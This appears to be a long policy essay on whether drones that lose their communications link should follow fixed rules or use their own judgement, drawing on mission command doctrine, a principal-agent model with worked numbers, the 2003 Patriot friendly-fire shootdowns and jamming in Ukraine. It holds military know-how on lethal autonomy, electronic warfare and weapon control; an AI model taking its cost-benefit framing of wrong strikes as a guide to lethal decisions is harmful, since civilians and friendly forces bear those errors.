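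An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) objects to making automated processes stop and wait for a person, and proposes building the commander's intent into the algorithm beforehand. This could produce either kind of weapon, depending on how engineers encode the intent. If they translate it into "strike vehicles heading for these coordinates while the bridge is standing", they have written a better fixed rule, but a weapon whose software has to interpret a stored sentence is using judgement, no matter how far in advance people wrote the sentence.

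### The comparison with mission command

Armies have long left such decisions to people. Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates the aim and let them choose the method. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) traces this practice to Prussian reformers who concluded, after Napoleon had beaten their army, that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The manual also quotes a 1905 American regulation that told officers to avoid detailed instructions if the situation might change before an order arrived, and instead to stress the objective and leave the means open. A drone that has lost its link is in much the same position as an officer whose new orders have not arrived.

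Two US Air Force majors have taken this comparison seriously. Heins (2018), in *Letting Go of the Loop*, a paper for the Naval War College, calls mission command "precisely how autonomous weapons must function", since they will meet unexpected situations with no way to ask for approval. He accepts that cutting the link to a human operator removes the human failsafe. But he argues that commanders already take this risk with people, who also sometimes behave unexpectedly, and that they can train and correct machines as they do soldiers.

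Of the seven principles of the Army's doctrine that Michael discusses, the most useful for a weapon designer is disciplined initiative, which requires subordinates to follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. A weapon built on this principle would follow its pre-set rule wherever the rule fitted and use its own judgement only elsewhere.

Advocates use the term "mission command" in different senses. Many officers, Nichols among them, define it as centralised planning and decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticises that definition as empty, because even the Russian understanding of command leaves execution to subordinates. In its stricter definition, the superior sets only the intent and the subordinate decides as much as possible. A Harpy already meets the looser definition, since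 it carries out a plan far from headquarters, but only a weapon that makes mission decisions would meet the stricter one. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* takes a position in between, in which the commander delegates control to a machine but keeps command by setting a framework of authority for it.

The comparison is weakest on how a commander comes to trust a subordinate. Michael describes how Prussian officers trained for three years, served for a time as non-commissioned officers and passed difficult examinations. By the end they thought like the people whose wishes they would have to interpret. He admits that some of a commander's guidance is not "easily programmable". He would also rather have a person acknowledge an order, in words or body language, than a machine blink a green light.

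Machines also have a stranger mix of abilities than people do. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer who wants the Pentagon to treat AI agents as subordinates, cites test results from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, succeeded six times out of six at a robotics task rated at 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A captain who has seen a lieutenant plan a good attack can safely assume that the lieutenant can read a map, but cannot safely assume that a model that succeeds at a hard task can do an easy one. The model's record on known tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle situations nobody foresaw.

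Whether AI agents can understand a commander's intent at all is disputed. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, holds that AI systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately or give consequences their moral weight. Nichols reports that his own agents can receive intent, after some early failures on his part. But his evidence comes from a hobby project in which agents running on computers in his basement look for underpriced hardware. Their mistakes cost only his own money, and he is the only person who checks the results. He doesn't ask anyone to extend this to weapons, and his pilot programme would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning physical attack.

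A lieutenant is also answerable for what he does, and knows it. As Nichols observes, tasks can pass down a chain of command to an agent, but answerability cannot, because an agent has no career to end and no guilty mind to punish. The commander who fielded it has to carry that share as well. Heins sees an advantage in machines here, since a force could bring every copy to the same standard and correct them all at once. (The same uniformity could put one fault into every copy.)

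Armies may also be reluctant to delegate, even to people. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) argues that modern networks, which can show a distant headquarters what a squad is doing, tempt senior commanders to take decisions back. If this is right, armies adopted mission command partly because their communications were bad. The history of mission command then gives some support for delegating to a drone that has lost its link, but very little if the link still works.

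### When it pays to delegate

Economists and political scientists have a general theory of this choice, which they also apply to firms and to legislatures that delegate to government agencies. Someone with authority, called the principal, can fix an action in advance or let someone else, called the agent, decide. Delegating is better than fixing the action when the agent knows more about the situation and wants much the same things as the principal.

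A simple version of the theory shows how these two considerations trade off. Suppose the best place to strike varies around the point that planners chose, with a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, and the loss from a strike is the square of its distance from the best place. The average loss from striking the planned point is then 4. An agent on the spot can see the best place, but it always strikes half a kilometre to one side because its aims differ slightly from the commander's. The loss is then only 0.25, so the commander should delegate.

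If σ is the spread of situations around the plan and b is the gap in aims, delegation is better than a fixed rule whenever b² < σ². If the agent also makes random errors of typical size n, the condition becomes b² + n² < σ². Either poor perception or a large enough difference in aims can therefore make the fixed rule better, even if the agent is faultless in the other respect.

A drone has no ambition or fear, but its aims can still differ from the commander's, as a disloyal officer's would, because people stated them badly or the software misread them. So b may not be close to zero. For example, a drone whose designers told it to destroy as many vehicles as possible would attack the retreating column without regard to the bridge.

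The drone has a better view of the road than headquarters does, but it probably has no information about whether a ceasefire is due that evening, whether an allied unit has just taken the village, or why the bridge mattered. A lieutenant who attended the briefing may know some of this. The theory therefore favours giving the weapon decisions that depend on what its sensors can detect, usually target decisions, before those that depend on the state of the war, usually mission decisions.

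The collapsed bridge is an exception, because the drone could detect the damage with its own sensors. A commander could allow for such cases by letting the drone abort its task based on what it detects, but not choose a new one. This fits a common result in the theory, that the principal often does best by letting the agent choose freely within limits.

### A worked example

The following example puts numbers on the choice. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real weapon.

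A force has to decide what its strike drones will do after they lose their link. Planners have foreseen a share q of the situations that may then arise. As before, a right strike is worth 1, an abort is worth 0, and a wrong strike is worth −C.

| | Foreseen situations (share q) | Unforeseen situations (share 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Always strikes rightly | Always aborts |
| Independent judgement | Strikes wrongly at rate e, otherwise strikes rightly | Strikes rightly at rate s and wrongly at rate w, otherwise aborts |

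The fixed rule is worth q on average. Judgement is worth q(1 − e − eC) in the foreseen situations plus (1 − q)(s − wC) in the unforeseen ones. Subtracting the value of the rule gives the advantage of judgement:

(1 − q)(s − wC) − q·e(1 + C)

The left-hand part is the gain from using judgement where following the rule would have meant giving up. The right-hand part is the loss from using judgement in attacks that would have succeeded under the rule. Each attack spoiled this way adds 1 + C to the loss: 1 for missing the enemy and C for hitting something else.

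Suppose a weapon that uses its own judgement succeeds in 70% of unforeseen situations (s = 0.7) and strikes wrongly in 5% of them (w = 0.05). In foreseen situations, it strikes wrongly 2% of the time (e = 0.02). If planners foresaw 80% of situations, the advantage of judgement is 0.124 − 0.026C, which is positive only if C is below about 4.8. If they foresaw only 40%, the advantage is 0.412 − 0.038C, which is positive only if C is below about 10.8.

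| Share of situations foreseen | Judgement is better if a wrong strike costs less than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.6 |
| 40% | 10.8 |
| 60% | 8.4 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 0.7 |

Above about 97%, judgement is worse even if wrong strikes cost nothing, because it spoils more good attacks than it adds.

A commander who sets C at 4.8 would accept one wrong strike in exchange for about five right ones. That might be reasonable far out at sea, where a wrong strike would usually waste little more than a munition. On a road that refugees are using, most commanders would set C far higher, and the fixed rule would be the better choice in every row of the table.

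The table also shows the value of writing better rules. If planners raise the share of situations they have foreseen from 80% to 90%, the break-even cost falls by more than half. Judgement is worth most to a force whose planners can anticipate little, but such a force may find it cheaper to improve its planning first, at least until there are too many conditions to manage.

When 80% of situations are foreseen, judgement causes more wrong strikes in foreseen situations (1.6% of all missions) than in unforeseen ones (1%). If e, the error rate in foreseen situations, rises from 2% to 5%, the break-even cost drops from 4.8 to 2. A designer who wants judgement to be worth more than the rule should therefore start by preventing it from interfering where the rule already works.

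Disciplined initiative is a way to do this. The drone would follow its rule in foreseen situations and use judgement only in unforeseen ones. If it could always tell the two apart, e would be zero, and judgement would be better than the rule alone whenever C was below s/w, or 14, whatever share of situations the planners had foreseen. In practice the drone would sometimes misjudge which situation it was in, and some of those mistakes would end in wrong strikes. The combination would still be better than unrestricted judgement at any value of C, as long as it made fewer such errors, so a force would seem to have little reason to buy unrestricted judgement instead.

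### What the force should pay for it

A weapon's own judgement matters only when the weapon loses its link to the operator, who otherwise decides. The force should therefore multiply the advantage of judgement over a fixed rule by the chance of losing the link, and compare the result with the extra cost of the system.

Suppose a right strike is worth $100,000 to the force and a wrong strike costs it twice that. If 80% of situations are foreseen, the advantage of independent judgement over a fixed rule after link loss is 0.072 of a right strike, or $7,200. If 40% are foreseen, the advantage is 0.336 of a right strike, or $33,600.

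| Share foreseen | Worth per drone if 10% lose their link | Worth per drone if 50% lose their link |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $720 | $3,600 |
| 40% | $3,360 | $16,800 |

Development and testing could make judgement too expensive, but hardware is unlikely to, since it costs much the same for either design. If development and testing cost $100 million, they add $1,000 to each drone for a force that buys 100,000, and judgement is worth buying in every case in the table except the $720 one. For a force that buys 5,000, they add $20,000 to each, and judgement isn't worth buying in any of the cases. A large force that expects heavy jamming therefore has far more reason to pay for judgement than a small one that expects little.

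### What the model leaves out

The model is biased towards the fixed rule because it assumes that the rule always aborts when something unforeseen happens. A drone that flies on to fixed coordinates may strike the wrong thing. If 80% of situations were foreseen and the rule struck wrongly in more than about 13% of the unforeseen ones, judgement would be better no matter how harmful a wrong strike was. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which fixed rule is used.

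The calculation also assumes that an abort does no harm, which is wrong for a weapon that defends a ship. If each abort does 1 unit of harm, the break-even harm with 80% of cases foreseen rises from 4.8 units to about 10.5.

The model also holds s and w fixed, which biases the result in the same direction. A well-designed drone would require more certainty before striking if its commander set a higher C, as in the 85% example, so it would attack less often and make fewer mistakes. At a very high C, it would abort in almost every unforeseen situation, and there it would do no worse than the rule. This only works if the drone can accurately estimate its own uncertainty, which is hardest in situations unlike any in its training.

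The enemy can also change these numbers. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that when AI becomes good at solving a problem, an adversary will change the problem, for instance by using tactics new to the software. This would lower the share of foreseen situations, which seems to favour judgement, but it would also lower s and raise w. If a weapon that follows the rule really does abort in strange situations, a surprise means only a lost attack, while a weapon that uses judgement may be led into a wrong strike.

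C may also differ between the two designs. Research that Just Security cites suggests that national security experts may be less forgiving of a mistaken attack by an AI-directed system than of one by a person, and might retaliate to punish a rival for delegating a lethal decision to a machine. It is unclear whether they would react as strongly to a mistaken attack by a weapon following a fixed rule. If they would not, C is higher for the weapon that uses its own judgement, and the break-even figures above favour judgement too much.

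The model also adds up missions as if each drone's mistakes were independent, although drones with the same software may all fail together. It includes only one force, without a rival that may be building such weapons too.

The hardest problem is estimating s and w in advance, because they describe how the weapon performs in situations nobody has thought of. The closest available test is for a separate team to invent situations and keep them secret from the designers. If the drone makes no wrong strikes in 60 such tests, the team can be about 95% confident that its true rate of wrong strikes is no higher than 5%, the value of w in the example. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 tests with no wrong strikes. Both figures hold only if the invented situations resemble those the drone will meet in war.

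## The argument that commanders want weapons they can control

No test can fully establish how a weapon will behave in situations nobody has imagined, so commanders have to decide how far to trust it. A common argument is that they will not trust a weapon that decides for itself. Commanders are accountable for the force their troops use, so they value weapons whose behaviour they can foresee, and independent judgement makes behaviour harder to foresee. On this argument, they will prefer weapons with pre-programmed responses.

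The claim about responsibility is hard to dispute. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. The mistake wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. An officer who launches a drone that decides for itself has to accept the same responsibility before anyone knows what it will decide.

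### Foreseeing a weapon's behaviour and correcting it

In his 2016 study of operational risk, Scharre writes that operators control an autonomous system when they can predict what it will do in the place where they use it, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it goes wrong. He measures the danger of losing control by a weapon's damage potential, the harm it could do before somebody stops it. That depends on the size of its warhead, how many shots it carries, how far and fast it can go, and how long a correction takes.

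An incident from the Kosovo war shows how much correcting a weapon in flight can matter. On 17 April 1999 an American F-15E launched a weapon at the reported coordinates of a Serbian radar. A crew member steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left he steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing identifiable as a radar.

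Commanders cannot correct a drone that way once it loses its link, so their control over it depends entirely on predicting what it will do. The argument is therefore strongest for the weapons in question here.

But the same incident shows that "foresee" can refer to a weapon's action or to the result of that action. If the crew had lost the link and the weapon had flown on to its coordinates, it would have destroyed a church. The crew would have foreseen the weapon's action but not this result. The reverse is also possible. Scharre points out that nobody can predict exactly when a self-driving car will stop or turn, because it has to respond to whatever is on the road. A car that made a fixed sequence of turns would be easier to predict, but it would soon crash. Passengers in a self-driving car rely on the prediction that they will arrive safely.

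Independent judgement therefore makes a weapon's actions harder to predict, but it could make the results either harder or easier to predict. Commanders answer mainly for results, though investigators of a bad strike will also ask whether the officer took reasonable care. That is easier to show when the weapon follows a fixed rule, because an officer who chose the coordinates can produce the intelligence behind them. An officer who relied on a drone's judgement can produce only the drone's test record.

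### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, provides some of the best evidence on how commanders react when a weapon surprises them. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, people would have tolerated many mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode.

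That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because crews had too little time to handle ballistic missile attacks manually. After the war, the Army trusted the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley, who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote a paper in 1992 on the hazards of automated air defence, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

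When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, they deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. These were there mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against missiles that home on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

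Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as a radar-homing missile. The electronic identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, failed. According to Scharre, this battery needed a person's approval to fire, but the operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the launch. Both crew members died. The Register (2004) reported that Britain's defence ministry blamed a "system error" and criticised inexperienced American troops for relying heavily on technology. The ministry also said the troops lacked equipment that might have helped them recognise the aircraft.

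Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people time for a second look. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile in the sky, the interceptor's own seeker probably picked up a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

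Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft, but nobody died.

The Defense Science Board could not determine every cause, but it identified several weaknesses. The identification system had performed just as badly in training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries received little information from other radars. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks but not for this war. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

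Mistakes were likely because so many friendly aircraft were flying. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each of the nine enemy missiles. If Patriot had misidentified one flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, required them to get specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Hawley calls it lucky that the Iraqis launched no more missiles. The Air Force still held authority over firing when he wrote in 2017. The Army also added checks on the decision to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, though it did not lengthen their training much.

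### What commanders gave up for control

The Air Force gave up a working missile defence after only two mistakes because it had lost confidence in what the weapon would do. The mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements, a share that Army investigators called unacceptable. But the Defense Science Board estimated that a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per opportunity was around one in a million. If commanders treated a weapon that uses its own judgement the same way, it would have to meet a very demanding standard.

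Before the deaths, the Army had used Patriot's automatic mode for 12 years despite near misses, Hawley's warnings and exercises in which, Scharre reports, batteries repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. Leaders sometimes insist on control before anyone has died, as the Pentagon's refusal to field the LOCAAS search weapon shows, but with Patriot they did so only after people had been killed.

Whose people are at risk also matters. The Army operated Patriot and got the credit when it stopped a missile, while its mistakes killed aircrew from other services. The Air Force, which took away Patriot's firing authority, was responsible for many of the aircraft that Patriot might hit. Commanders may therefore demand less control over a weapon if its likely victims are not their own people, and less still if they are the enemy's.

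Patriot's record is also a problem for the argument's conclusion, because Patriot followed fixed rules. Its response to the order on 2 April was predictable to anyone who knew which mode the batteries were in. The standby order, which commanders had introduced to get more control, gave the officer one more setting to keep in mind. Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". People can foresee a pre-programmed response only if they know the program well and remember it under pressure.

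Defenders of fixed rules can reply that such mistakes can at least be traced. In *Hands on the Trigger*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that engineers can work out afterwards why an if-then program did what it did, but cannot do the same for a system that learned its rules from data. This is an advantage, because once investigators had traced the false missile to interference and the launch to the mode setting, the Army could train crews to avoid a repeat. But Scharre wrote 13 years later that nobody was sure why the missile had hit the F/A-18.

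### When every weapon makes the same mistake

People who favour independent judgement often answer that soldiers are unpredictable too. Ramos had elite troops, air support and good communications, and he still gave the wrong order. If commanders can accept such mistakes from people, as Heins argued, they should be able to accept a machine that errs no more often.

Scharre replies that different people tend to make different mistakes. One soldier's error can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same error in the same way at once. Identical weapons might, because a flaw in one weapon's software is probably in all of them. Such correlated failure can be disastrous even if the weapons make no more mistakes on average than soldiers do.

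Suppose a force sends out 1,000 weapons, each with an independent 5% chance of a wrong strike. It should expect 50 wrong strikes, give or take about 7, and the chance of more than 100 is below one in a hundred million. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same software, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes every weapon strike wrongly. The average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance of no wrong strikes and a 5% chance of 1,000.

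The two forces are equally good by the break-even formula for judgement, which uses only averages, but few commanders would agree. An army can absorb 50 wrong strikes spread along a front, whereas 1,000 at once could lose it a battle or an ally. Scharre makes a similar comparison when he says that the Patriot shootdowns, though tragic, did not change the course of the war.

Most real cases would fall in between, with some causes of error shared and others not. If *n* weapons each have a chance *p* of a wrong strike, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). For the 1,000 weapons above, this gives:

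| Correlation between any two weapons' errors | Average number of wrong strikes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to detect in a trial of a few dozen weapons, but it would more than triple the spread of outcomes in a force of 1,000.

A force can reduce this danger by using more than one program. If half the weapons ran one program and half ran another, each with its own 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing all 1,000 would fall from 5% to 0.25%. However, the chance that at least 500 would strike wrongly would nearly double, to 9.75%, and the force would have to pay to develop and test two programs.

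It could also send the weapons in waves. If it sent 100 first and could see what they hit before sending the rest, a shared flaw would cause 100 wrong strikes instead of 1,000. This takes longer and gives up the advantage of attacking all at once.

Scharre probably overstates how differently people behave. Armies work hard to make their soldiers act alike. The US Army had trained all its Patriot operators to trust the same software, so a person in the loop was a weak safeguard against the computer's mistakes. If one operator would approve a bad shot, another was much more likely to approve it too.

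Weapons that share the same rule or the same judgement can all fail at once, so this risk alone doesn't favour fixed rules. Jamming, for example, can turn back every drone that is set to fly home when jammed. But people have a better chance of finding the flaws in a fixed rule beforehand, at least if the rule is short. A flaw in a weapon's judgement is likely to appear in a situation that no tester thought of, and an enemy with a new trick can put hundreds of weapons into that situation at once.

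### Whether better software would be easier to foresee

The argument depends on judgement always being harder to predict than rules, which may not stay true as software improves. A capable system can recognise more situations and respond sensibly to them, so its results could become more consistent even though nobody could list its actions in advance.

Rules also become much less clear as they multiply. Scharre cites estimates that the software industry makes 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. A weapon with enough rules to cover every situation that good judgement could handle might be no more predictable than a weapon that uses judgement.

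Learned software, though, can fail in ways that are very hard to anticipate. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which neural networks labelled images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Today's models are far better, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still regards the underlying problem as unsolved. A system can do well on data like its training data and then fail without warning on anything else. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, for example, would do worse on pictures of Russia or Germany. A commander planning a war in a new place would therefore have reason to doubt test results from somewhere else.

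Steckler (2026), a researcher and former Army aviation officer, gives further reasons for doubt in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The best object-detection models that fit on portable hardware perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and reasoning models on a drone take far longer than a battle allows. Fixing one fault can also create another. When engineers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more often. Enemies will also try to cause mistakes. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

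Some of these limits come from today's chips and may not last, but even with better software, commanders would need convincing evidence that a weapon was reliable. If they wanted 95% confidence that it made fewer than one wrong strike in a million opportunities, roughly the rate that led to Patriot's removal, testers would need about three million trials without a wrong strike. They could run that many only in simulation, and the results would be only as reliable as the simulation was realistic. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would cause hundreds of accidents over millions of encounters between weapons and friendly forces, but Scharre warns that it may sound safe to an official who is not used to such figures.

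### What officers tell researchers

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army War College and the US Naval War College, where many future generals and admirals study. Most ranked from major to colonel or the naval equivalents. He randomly assigned each officer one of five descriptions of a military technology that used AI. Four varied whether the technology made tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. The fifth, the baseline, left out these details. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

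They generally distrusted all the technologies, and distrusted machine oversight of strategic decisions most. Their trust was 18.8% lower than in the baseline when machines oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5% lower when people did. So far this fits the control argument well.

The results for tactical decisions under machine oversight, the version closest to a disconnected drone, fit the control argument badly. Officers supported this version more than the other three, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected in pursuit of shared goals, which is close to foreseeing a weapon's behaviour in the sense used in the control argument. These officers were willing to support adopting a weapon without that belief. Lushenko suggests that they hoped the weapon would shorten the time between finding a target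 and striking it, and that they may have felt obliged to accept a kind of warfare they did not like.

The survey used a convenience sample, which does not represent the American military as a whole, and officers risked nothing by rating a weapon highly. The officers also did not have to choose between a fixed rule and independent judgement, and a machine-supervised weapon might use either. The results are good evidence that distrust alone will not stop officers from backing a weapon, but little evidence of which design they would pick.

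Ramos draws on personal experience to argue the opposite. He thinks AI might have helped him in 2009 by combining reports and pointing out contradictions, but he wants people to keep the decision to kill. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or high in the air, where there is little to confuse them. In close combat on the ground, he argues, AI cannot replace human judgement however much data and computing power it has.

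His story supports the first claim better than the last. He made his mistake because several sources agreed and were wrong, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would call a failure of prediction. That is little evidence about whether a machine could judge what the shot was worth. But the essay is good evidence of what commanders want, because even an officer who has made a serious error would rather trust another officer than a machine. However, he writes about soldiers who are present to make the decision, and a drone that has lost its communications link cannot get a decision from anyone.

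### Who chooses the weapon, and under what pressure

Even if commanders want control, they may not get it, because other people usually buy the weapons. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that many military accidents have their causes in the years when officials set the requirements and contractors wrote the software, with little input from the people who would use it. One of his examples is an earlier Patriot failure, in February 1991, when a battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown during long continuous operation until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

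Sceptics of the control argument point out that armies have fielded unreliable weapons many times, and Dhahran is a good example. But this often happens because the people who know about a fault are not talking to the people who depend on the weapon. The crew at Dhahran did not choose to accept the risk, so the case doesn't show that informed commanders are happy with weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict. It does show that a weapon can enter service whether or not they are happy with it.

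The slow spread of autonomy does not prove that commanders reject it. Steckler lists eight barriers to the adoption of AI by the American military, including slow procurement, politics, weak industry and the difficulty of fitting new systems into old units. Most of them have little to do with control. The Army took 12 years to replace even its physical fitness test, where control of weapons was not at issue. Steckler still expects trust to determine how widely forces eventually use AI, and he warns that cutting tests or carelessly handing over lethal decisions could make soldiers less willing to adopt it.

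Commanders' insistence on control will also depend on how the war is going. The Air Force could sideline Patriot in 2003 because Iraq had few missiles left to fire and the coalition was winning. Scharre thinks weaker armies, or those defending a state whose survival is in doubt, may logically accept greater risks. Steckler likewise expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers he describes, although it would not immediately give a force better software or more factories. The control argument is therefore most convincing for a strong military in peacetime or a limited war.

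### Control by limiting what the weapon may do

Commanders can keep control without choosing a weapon that follows fixed rules, most obviously by keeping a person involved in the decision to fire whenever the communications link works. American bases use a system called C-RAM to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Its computer detects and tracks each one and blocks off the space around friendly aircraft, and a person confirms the target before the gun fires. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Such a pause may stop operators from approving attacks without thinking, but it doesn't give commanders control of a drone that has lost contact.

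Scharre distinguishes three sets of rules for disconnected weapons. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already authorised. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one may attack targets that it finds on its own. These categories describe what a weapon may attack, however it makes its decisions. A Harpy follows a fixed rule, but it belongs at the fail-deadly end because nobody has approved the particular radar it will hit.

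By contrast, if the drone on its way to the bridge may attack only the column its operator chose, but may decide for itself to fly home, it uses independent judgement and is also fail-safe. Its commander, unlike a Harpy's, can foresee everything it is allowed to do. As long as it identifies the column correctly, its judgement can only prevent attacks that would have happened under a fixed order to strike. Someone who cares about control therefore has more reason to object to the Harpy's wide search than to this drone's freedom to turn back.

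The drone could still turn back when it should have attacked, and a shared flaw could make every drone in the force do so at once. An enemy who learned how to make an intact bridge look collapsed might cause this on purpose. The commander's attack would fail, but the drones would not have hit anyone they were not sent to hit.

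## The argument that jamming and speed push decisions onto the weapon

Advocates of autonomy argue that in modern war a commander's orders will often reach a weapon too late or not at all, so the weapon has to decide. Scharre told The Cipher Brief that countries might build fully autonomous weapons because machines decide faster than people, even if they don't decide better, and because combat drones may have to fly where the enemy jams their communications. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, because a drone that depends on its operator becomes useless when the link breaks.

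The argument assumes that the link between operator and weapon cannot be kept, that people cannot fully specify the target beforehand, and that doing nothing is worse than the mistakes the weapon is expected to make. If any of these assumptions is false, a force can do without a weapon that decides for itself. If the link holds, a person can stay at the controls. If the target can be specified beforehand, the force can program a strike on fixed coordinates, and if doing nothing is the better option, it can have the drone abort.

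### Jamming in Ukraine

A jammer transmits strongly on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can't pick out the operator's signal. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, is based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect a single valuable object out to 200 or 300 metres, and large ones that cover far more ground. Ukrainian drones flying into Russia have to cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, and hills or buildings can block the signal.

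In 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a technology accelerator set up by the Ukrainian government, expected that pilots at the front would soon have no connection to their drones, according to West Hawaii Today's *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones*. By late 2026 this was only partly true. Pilots on both sides had moved their video to higher frequencies, some of which the Ukrainian unit described in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* could not jam. Ukrainian officers claim that one of their systems stops 70–95% of radio-controlled drones in its area, but Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive* says this has not been independently verified. Even if the claim is accurate, some drones keep their link. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told The Kyiv Independent that any advantage is temporary.

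Russia's Shahed drones, which it calls Gerans, used to rely on satellite navigation to reach stored coordinates. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on defence technology, estimates that jamming diverted about 40% of the drones that attacked Kyiv early in the autumn of 2026 (Dima, 2026, *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești*). Russia responded by having pilots steer the drones by radio, and in October they hit bridges and warehouses with much more success. Ukraine built a second jamming system against the radio link. Beskrestnov says in Факти ICTV's *Нова навігація і польоти на низькій висоті* (2026) that a drone caught in it circles over the city looking for a signal, which gives the air defences time to shoot it down.

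Russia next responded with a navigation system called Susanin, which compares the view from the drone's camera with stored pictures of the ground. It needs no radio signal, but it is imprecise, and Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine* notes that bad weather or changes in the terrain can make it fail. If Susanin fails too, the drone works out a course for Kyiv from its last satellite position, using a compass, an altimeter and other sensors. As a result, Beskrestnov wrote in a post quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Russia now hits the city practically "at random". Strikes on 2 and 3 December killed 13 civilians, according to Kyiv's mayor.

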